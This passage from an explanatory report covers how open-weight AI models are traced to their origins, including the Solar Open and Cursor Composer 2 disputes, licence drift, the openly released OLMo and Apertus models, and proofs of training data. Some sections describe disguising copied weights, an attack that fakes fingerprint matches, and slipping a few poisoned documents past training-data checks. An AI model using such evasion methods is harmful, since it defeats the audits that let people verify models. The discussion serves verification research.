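Solar Open was therefore no closer to GLM than to Phi. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. A copied layer should match its original much better than it matches other layers, but the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for corresponding layers and 0.94 for all other pairs.

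The new analysis removed the evidence for copying but did not prove that Upstage had trained the model from scratch. Sionic AI notes that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of the model and are not enough to settle the question alone. It recommends HuRef and REEF as better methods, although REEF missed more than a third of the pairs of related models in Zhang and Goldstein's test.

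Upstage answered the accusation by presenting its training records at a public verification meeting in Seoul. Such records can show whether a model started from random weights or from another model's weights. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 200,000 text fragments gives the correct next fragment a probability of roughly one in 200,000, whereas a copy of GLM would do far better from the first training step. A developer could fake a log of these scores but would struggle to fake a matching series of saved models, because an examiner could resume training from one saved model and check whether the result resembled the next.

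Digital Today reports that many people in the AI community found the accusation unpersuasive, and that a machine learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao publicly rejected it. The dispute was over within days. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the science minister thanked both chief executives and a presidential adviser praised the "clean resolution". Because both models' weights are public, anyone who still has doubts can run a better test.

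### Retraining, disguise and false claims

Someone who copies a model may try to hide the copying. Zeng and colleagues list ways to alter the weights without changing the model's answers, such as reordering its internal positions, flipping signs and rescaling or rotating matrices. Their method undoes the reordering by finding the best match between the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word fragment. It then compares the attention matrices with a measure that rotation and rescaling don't affect.

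Heavy retraining is harder to undo because it changes what the model has learned. Zeng and colleagues confirmed that HuRef becomes less reliable after extensive further training. Their own method still recognised models after training on up to 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

Zhang and Goldstein tried a more drastic change. They took a small Qwen model with 896 internal positions, deleted its embeddings and trained it again with a different vocabulary. They then estimated the probability of a match by chance as:

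p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here n is the number of positions, and c measures how well the best reordering lines up the two models' embeddings, up to a maximum of n. The factor n! accounts for all the orderings the search could have chosen. With 896 positions, c has to exceed about 102 before p falls below 1. After 1.6 billion fragments of training, c was 94.5, so the method found no match. After 3.3 billion, c was 179.6 and p was estimated at 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Training had rebuilt the deleted embeddings to fit the rest of the model, which still had Qwen's arrangement.

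Such a tiny probability rules out coincidence, but the match could still have an innocent explanation. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models from two sets of random starting numbers on two datasets. Models with the same starting numbers matched even when their data differed, so two developers who happened to use the same starting numbers could appear to have copied each other. Models with the same data but different starting numbers did not match. A weight fingerprint therefore can't normally reveal distillation, because the student model has its own starting numbers.

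The method also doesn't show which model was built from the other. If two models match, either could be the parent, or both could come from a third. Investigators need release dates or training records to tell these possibilities apart.

A dishonest accuser could even fake a match. HuRef calculates its fingerprint from a model's weights and some input text. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack that searched for inputs on which two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, would look alike. After 100 rounds, the attack raised their similarity from 28 to 95 per cent without changing either model. A neutral examiner could prevent this by choosing the inputs, or by using a method that needs none.

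### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, reportedly including a model name, and asked the company for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke writes that the admission confirmed long-running speculation.

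Kimi K2.5's weights were public, but Composer 2's were not, so outsiders couldn't compare the two sets. Even fingerprints based on a model's behaviour can require access to its internal numbers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal patterns associated with refusals. In its test, it correctly matched all 76 derived models to their base family, out of six, but a Cursor customer can't see those patterns in Composer 2.

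Cursor's admission settled the question, and Moonshot supported its account. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing how well possible base models understood code. Cursor continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good solutions to realistic programming tasks.

A Cursor executive said only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. Outsiders can't check this figure. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that three-quarters of Composer's ability came from Cursor, because reaching the same point without Kimi would have taken much more computation. If Cursor gave an auditor the weights, a fingerprint could probably confirm the connection to Kimi, but it couldn't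 measure how much each company had contributed.

### What Kimi's licence requires

The licences of Qwen2.5-14B, GLM-4.5-Air and Kimi K2.5 all allow other developers to build on the models, so these disputes were mainly about whether a developer had told the truth about its model.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition. If a company uses the model, or anything derived from it, in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, it must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The standard MIT licence requires a copyright notice only in copies of the work. Cursor's customers use Composer 2 as a service and never receive a copy, so without the added condition they might never see Moonshot's name.

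Cursor announced more than $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025, or over $80 million a month, so the public licence would seem to have required it to display the model's name. However, eWeek reports that Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. A licensor can agree different terms with a partner, so the missing name doesn't prove that Cursor broke a contract. Either way, users can't rely on such a condition to tell them which model they are using.

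### Licence terms that disappear

Licence terms often disappear without any public dispute. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. They found that in 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms by placing the result under a permissive licence. Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied nearly two million models on Hugging Face and found a similar drift away from restrictive terms from one generation of models to the next, often in breach of the original licence.

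Many of these developers may not have read the original licence, and some may have had separate permission. But such studies mostly rely on developers to say which model they started from, so they miss models whose makers hide this. Casper and colleagues list the need for better tools to trace open-weight models among the field's unsolved technical problems.

A hosting site could use fingerprints to look for undeclared parent models, but with millions of models to check, it would get many false alarms, as a backdoor detector would. Exact probabilities would help the site set a much stricter threshold. For each remaining match, someone would still have to work out which model came first, read its licence and ask whether the later model's developer had permission.

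## OLMo and Apertus, released with their training data

Investigators rely on fingerprints and private records because most developers don't publish how they made their models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes this information for its OLMo models, and three Swiss institutions do the same for Apertus. Outsiders can answer many more questions about these models than about Kimi K3, but they still have to trust the developers about part of the models' history.

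### What the two groups publish

Ai2's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of weights, code and data for every stage of training, along with all intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2 pre-trained the models on 5.9 trillion word fragments from web pages, scientific papers, code and encyclopedias. It then trained them on 100 billion fragments of harder material, such as mathematics, and about 50 billion from a mix that included long documents. The fine-tuning data is also public.

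EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They publish similar material, along with some records of what they left out. The European Open Source AI Index links to their lists of websites that had blocked automated collection.

Whether a model is "fully open" has to be judged separately for each version. The Swiss group released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the larger model on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller one on 4 trillion. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, said in its announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), that everything was open to inspection, including intermediate checkpoints, but also that the checkpoints and technical report would follow in the coming weeks. On the day of the release, outsiders could therefore check less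 about version 1.5 than about its predecessor.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives models up to 18 points for their weights, data, methods and licences. Olmo 3.1 and Apertus 70B both score 16, or 89 on a 100-point scale. They lose two points because the licences on their data require attribution.

### Who pays and who decides

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. The US National Science Foundation says it is contributing $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to an Ai2 project to build open models for scientists.

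In March 2026 GeekWire reported that the foundation planned to end its general annual funding of Ai2 and consider individual proposals instead, favouring practical uses of AI over open foundation models. The foundation said its strategies were still under development. Ai2's chief executive and a co-leader of OLMo left for Microsoft that month. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2 has continued to work on open models, and in October it released new software for training larger ones.

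Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead Apertus with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Both universities are federal institutions, and the group trained the model on the national supercomputer, so Swiss taxpayers pay much of the cost. Apertus is therefore an existing example of the public AI that Tan and colleagues propose. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider.

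Neither group has to earn back its costs by selling the model, which makes it easier to give everything away. But a foundation or a parliament can lose interest in paying for the next version.

### How capable the models are

Ai2 compared its base models with others in November 2025. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | Apertus (70 billion) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) |
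|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 80.5 | 63.0 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 43.4 | 17.4 | 56.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 32.5 | 65.6 |
| Humanities (MMLU) | 78.3 | 74.1 | 85.0 |

Olmo did about as well as Qwen2.5 on two of these tests and worse on the others, but Qwen2.5 was already a year old. Ai2's reasoning model came closer to the newer Qwen3 model of the same size, scoring 96.1 to Qwen3's 95.4 on MATH and 58.1 to Qwen3's 67.3 on graduate-level science questions. Ai2 says it used about a sixth as much training data as Alibaba.

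Ai2's newest Olmo models are Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, and the 7-billion-weight Olmo Hybrid, released in March 2026. Both are well behind the current leaders. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on its Intelligence Index and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33, but listed no score for Olmo or Apertus. Design for Online's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* gives that model 13.9 on an earlier version of the index. The best open-weight models scored 52 to 54 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The April scores and Olmo's may come from different versions of the index, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

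Schlag says Apertus isn't meant to compete with the leading companies' models. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that it was downloaded four million times in its first year, but that some early users called it "unusable". Ibrahim thinks version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, though it still has weaknesses on important tasks.

Researchers therefore know the most about models that are much less capable than the best ones. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights as the largest Olmo 3 model, so findings about Olmo may not apply to Kimi.

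### Tracing an answer to its training text

Michaelov and colleagues argue that how open a model needs to be depends on the research question. A closed model is enough to show that a task is possible, or to produce a mathematical proof that people can check. To explain how training data shaped a model's behaviour, researchers often need the data, checkpoints or both. Michaelov and colleagues name OLMo among the most open models available.

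One thing researchers can do with the data is search it for the source of an answer. Ai2's tool for this, OlmoTrace, works roughly as follows:

1. Ai2 builds an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.
2. The tool looks up pieces of the model's answer in the index. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among 6 trillion positions takes about 43 comparisons.
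3. The tool keeps long and unusual matches, because a phrase like "on the other hand" appears in millions of documents.
4. The user sees the matching documents next to the answer.

Willison tried OlmoTrace by asking Olmo 3 for a short conference biography of himself. The biography included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OlmoTrace found documents that shared phrases with the biography but were unrelated to him.

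The tool worked as designed, but it couldn't explain the mistake. A model can write a false sentence that appears nowhere in its data, or learn a fact from a text that uses different words. Even an exact match shows only that the model could have learned from that document. To find out whether the document affected the output, researchers would have to retrain the model without it. They can do this with Olmo because the rest of the data is public, though usually only on a small scale.

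### Looking for test questions in the data

A search for matching text is more useful for finding test questions that a model saw during training. Ai2 publishes a program that removes known test questions from training data, but such programs can miss a question that someone has reworded. For example, if a test includes a question about how long a train takes to travel 120 miles at 40 miles an hour, a web page with the same question about a bus has the same answer but may share no long run of words with the test.

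Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data for paraphrased test questions. Using Olmo 3's checkpoints, they showed that these paraphrases can make a model's progress look greater than it is.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and researchers find paraphrases of 100 of them in the data. The model gets 90 per cent of those right and 60 per cent of the other 400:

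(100 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.60) ÷ 500 = 66%

Its score on the questions it hadn't seen is 60 per cent, so the paraphrases may have added six points. But questions that people often copy may also be easier. Researchers can test this by comparing checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the paraphrases. If the model suddenly improves on those 100 questions and not on the rest, the paraphrases are probably responsible.

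Nobody outside Meta could run this check on Llama 4 when people accused the company of training on test questions.

### Finding when a behaviour began

Checkpoints also let researchers find out when a model learned something. Suppose a developer saves a copy of the model after every 5 billion word fragments, or about 1,200 copies over a training run of 6 trillion, and the finished model refuses to discuss a certain strike. If the refusals never stopped once they began, researchers can test the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After 11 tests, they would have narrowed their search to the 5 billion fragments that came just before the first refusals, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the data.

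Real behaviour often develops more gradually. In *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman (2026) lists research on how models gain and lose knowledge as one use of Ai2's models. In one such study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and colleagues continued training OLMo checkpoints with invented facts mixed into the data. Each time a fact appeared in the data, the probability the model gave it rose a little, then fell as training continued on other text. Later checkpoints were not significantly better at learning new facts than earlier ones.

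Chang and colleagues had to invent the facts so that none would already be in the model's training data. They also needed copies of the model from several stages of training, so they couldn't have done the experiment with only the finished weights.

### Whether the published data produced the weights

All of this assumes that Ai2 and the Swiss group trained their models on the data they published. There is no particular reason to doubt that they did. But Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, could train a model on pirated books and publish its weights with a clean dataset, and the mismatch would not be obvious.

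The most direct check is to repeat the training. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, says that people can completely retrain the models from what Ai2 has released. Ai2 reports that each of its chips processed 7,700 fragments a second for the 7-billion-weight model, so pre-training it again would take:

5.9 × 10¹² ÷ 7,700 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 213,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $430,000. The larger model has four to five times as many weights, so it would cost around $2 million. Few people would spend that much to confirm something they already believe, and nobody seems to have reported doing it.

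They probably wouldn't get identical weights anyway, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. During training, chips add up millions of products in an order that can depend on how the software divides the work. The rounding differences affect every later step and can grow, so comparing hashes of the two models would be useless.

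Comparing weight fingerprints wouldn't show whether Ai2 trained OLMo on the data it released, because a model retrained from the same random starting weights could match the fingerprint of Ai2's model even if Ai2 had used other data.

### Proofs of training data

Researchers have looked for a check that needs less computation and tolerates small differences. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose one, which they call a proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives an examiner the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. It must also commit in advance to the random numbers it will use, so that it can't pick convenient ones later. The examiner can then run two main tests.

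The first method is to repeat part of the training. The examiner starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that supposedly came next, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. For the smaller Olmo model, repeating the training on 5 billion tokens would take about 180 chip-hours and cost about $360.

The second test takes less computation because the examiner only has to run the model. A model tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, its average error falls from 3.00 to 2.90 on the text the developer says it trained on, and from 3.00 to 2.99 on other text. That fits the developer's account. If the error instead fell to 2.99 on both, the developer probably trained the model on something else.

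Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. Their tests caught many kinds of cheating, including every known attack on an earlier method that relied on repeating parts of the training.

These tests are much better at detecting a false account of most of the data than at detecting a small secret addition. If the developer adds 250 poisoned documents during one of 1,200 segments, the model will still have learned the published text, so the second test may detect nothing. An examiner who repeats 12 segments chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of including the altered one, and a 95 per cent chance would require repeating 95 per cent of the training. Even if the examiner repeats the altered segment, the change might be small enough to pass as a rounding difference.

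In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the rounding differences. Their method has the developer calculate more precisely than necessary and record how it rounded the borderline numbers. They used it to reproduce the training of a GPT-2 model exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Exact reproduction would reveal even a tiny secret change, but only to someone who repeated the segment of training containing it. The developer would also have to keep the rounding records from the start of training.

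A developer could even keep the data secret and publish only its hash, using the kind of mathematical proof mentioned earlier for backdoors. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). An examiner could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but each training step took 15 minutes to prove for a network with only 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years.

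Ai2 and the Swiss group didn't train their models under any of these schemes. But Olmo's published checkpoints let anyone with a modest budget repeat parts of the training, and Ai2 couldn't know in advance which parts people would choose. This makes a large lie risky, which is a good reason to believe the broad outline of Ai2's account.

Even a perfect proof would leave some of the data's history unknown. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the Olmo team, Ai2 distilled some of its fine-tuning data from other models, both open and closed. Anyone can read the text those models generated, but their developers haven't published everything that shaped it. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn that one model can pass its biases to another this way.

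### Openness and transparency in the 2025 index

Ai2 is unusually open, even among developers that publish weights. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its five main sources of public data. They asked the companies for reports and collected the information for six of them themselves. They did not score Ai2 or the Swiss group.

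The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New indicators and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years did worse, and Meta's score fell by 29 points.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs (open) | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open) | 30 |
| The other eight (closed) | About 35 |

The five open developers averaged about 50, so openness and transparency were somewhat correlated, but the correlation depends heavily on IBM's score of 95. Without IBM, the open average would be about 39. The three companies behind many of the best-known open-weight models disclosed less than the average closed developer.

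Having business customers may affect a company's score more than releasing open weights does. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer had the three highest scores. All three mainly sell to other companies, and Writer's main model is closed.

The scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether it is telling the truth, and a company can get a point for a statement that no outsider can check. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests, but outsiders could investigate that overlap in OLMo.

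### Objections to publishing the data

Copyright is a serious obstacle to releasing training data. Even where the law allows a company to train on a novel, it may not allow the company to publish a copy. Ai2 says it doesn't collect from sites that explicitly forbid it, including paywalled content, and the Swiss group respects similar requests. But the absence of a prohibition isn't permission, and someone other than the copyright holder may have posted the novel on a site that doesn't forbid collection. A licence on the whole dataset doesn't settle who owns each page in it.

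Publishing the training data lets authors find out whether it includes their work. Companies may see that as a reason for secrecy, since it could help authors sue them, but it isn't a good reason from anyone else's point of view.

The privacy objection is harder to answer because web pages contain people's addresses, illnesses and old arguments, and a developer can't recall a published dataset any more than it can recall weights. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, but there is no general way to erase it from a trained model. A closed developer may have trained on the same pages, and people can at least search a public dataset for their names and ask the developer to leave their details out of the next version. Still, publication makes private details easier to find. It would be better to let a few independent examiners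 see sensitive data, such as medical records, under supervision than to publish it, even though everyone else would have to trust the examiners.

The cost of publishing is easier to deal with. Ai2 (2026) says that Hugging Face is giving it nearly two petabytes of storage, enough for almost 1,300 copies of Kimi K3's weights. At $20 per terabyte per month, that much storage would cost about $40,000 a month, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

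Competition is probably the main reason companies keep their data secret. A company may spend years learning which data to collect, what to remove and how to mix the rest. If it publishes all this with the weights, rivals can use it to train their next models, making the cost of training even harder to earn back. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that universities should build fully open models because they can do research that has no clear path to revenue. That works for models the size of Olmo, but Hilf's comments suggest that even a well-funded non-profit struggles to build much larger ones.

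Landay also says that people can learn from open weights whether they can run a model, but need full openness to learn whether they can trust it. That slightly overstates the case, since people still have to trust Ai2 about small additions to the data. But a developer is much easier to trust when outsiders can test its account of the training at hundreds of points for a few hundred dollars each. A company worried about competitors could allow the same test later by publishing a model's data and checkpoints a year or two after release, when the recipe would be worth less to rivals.
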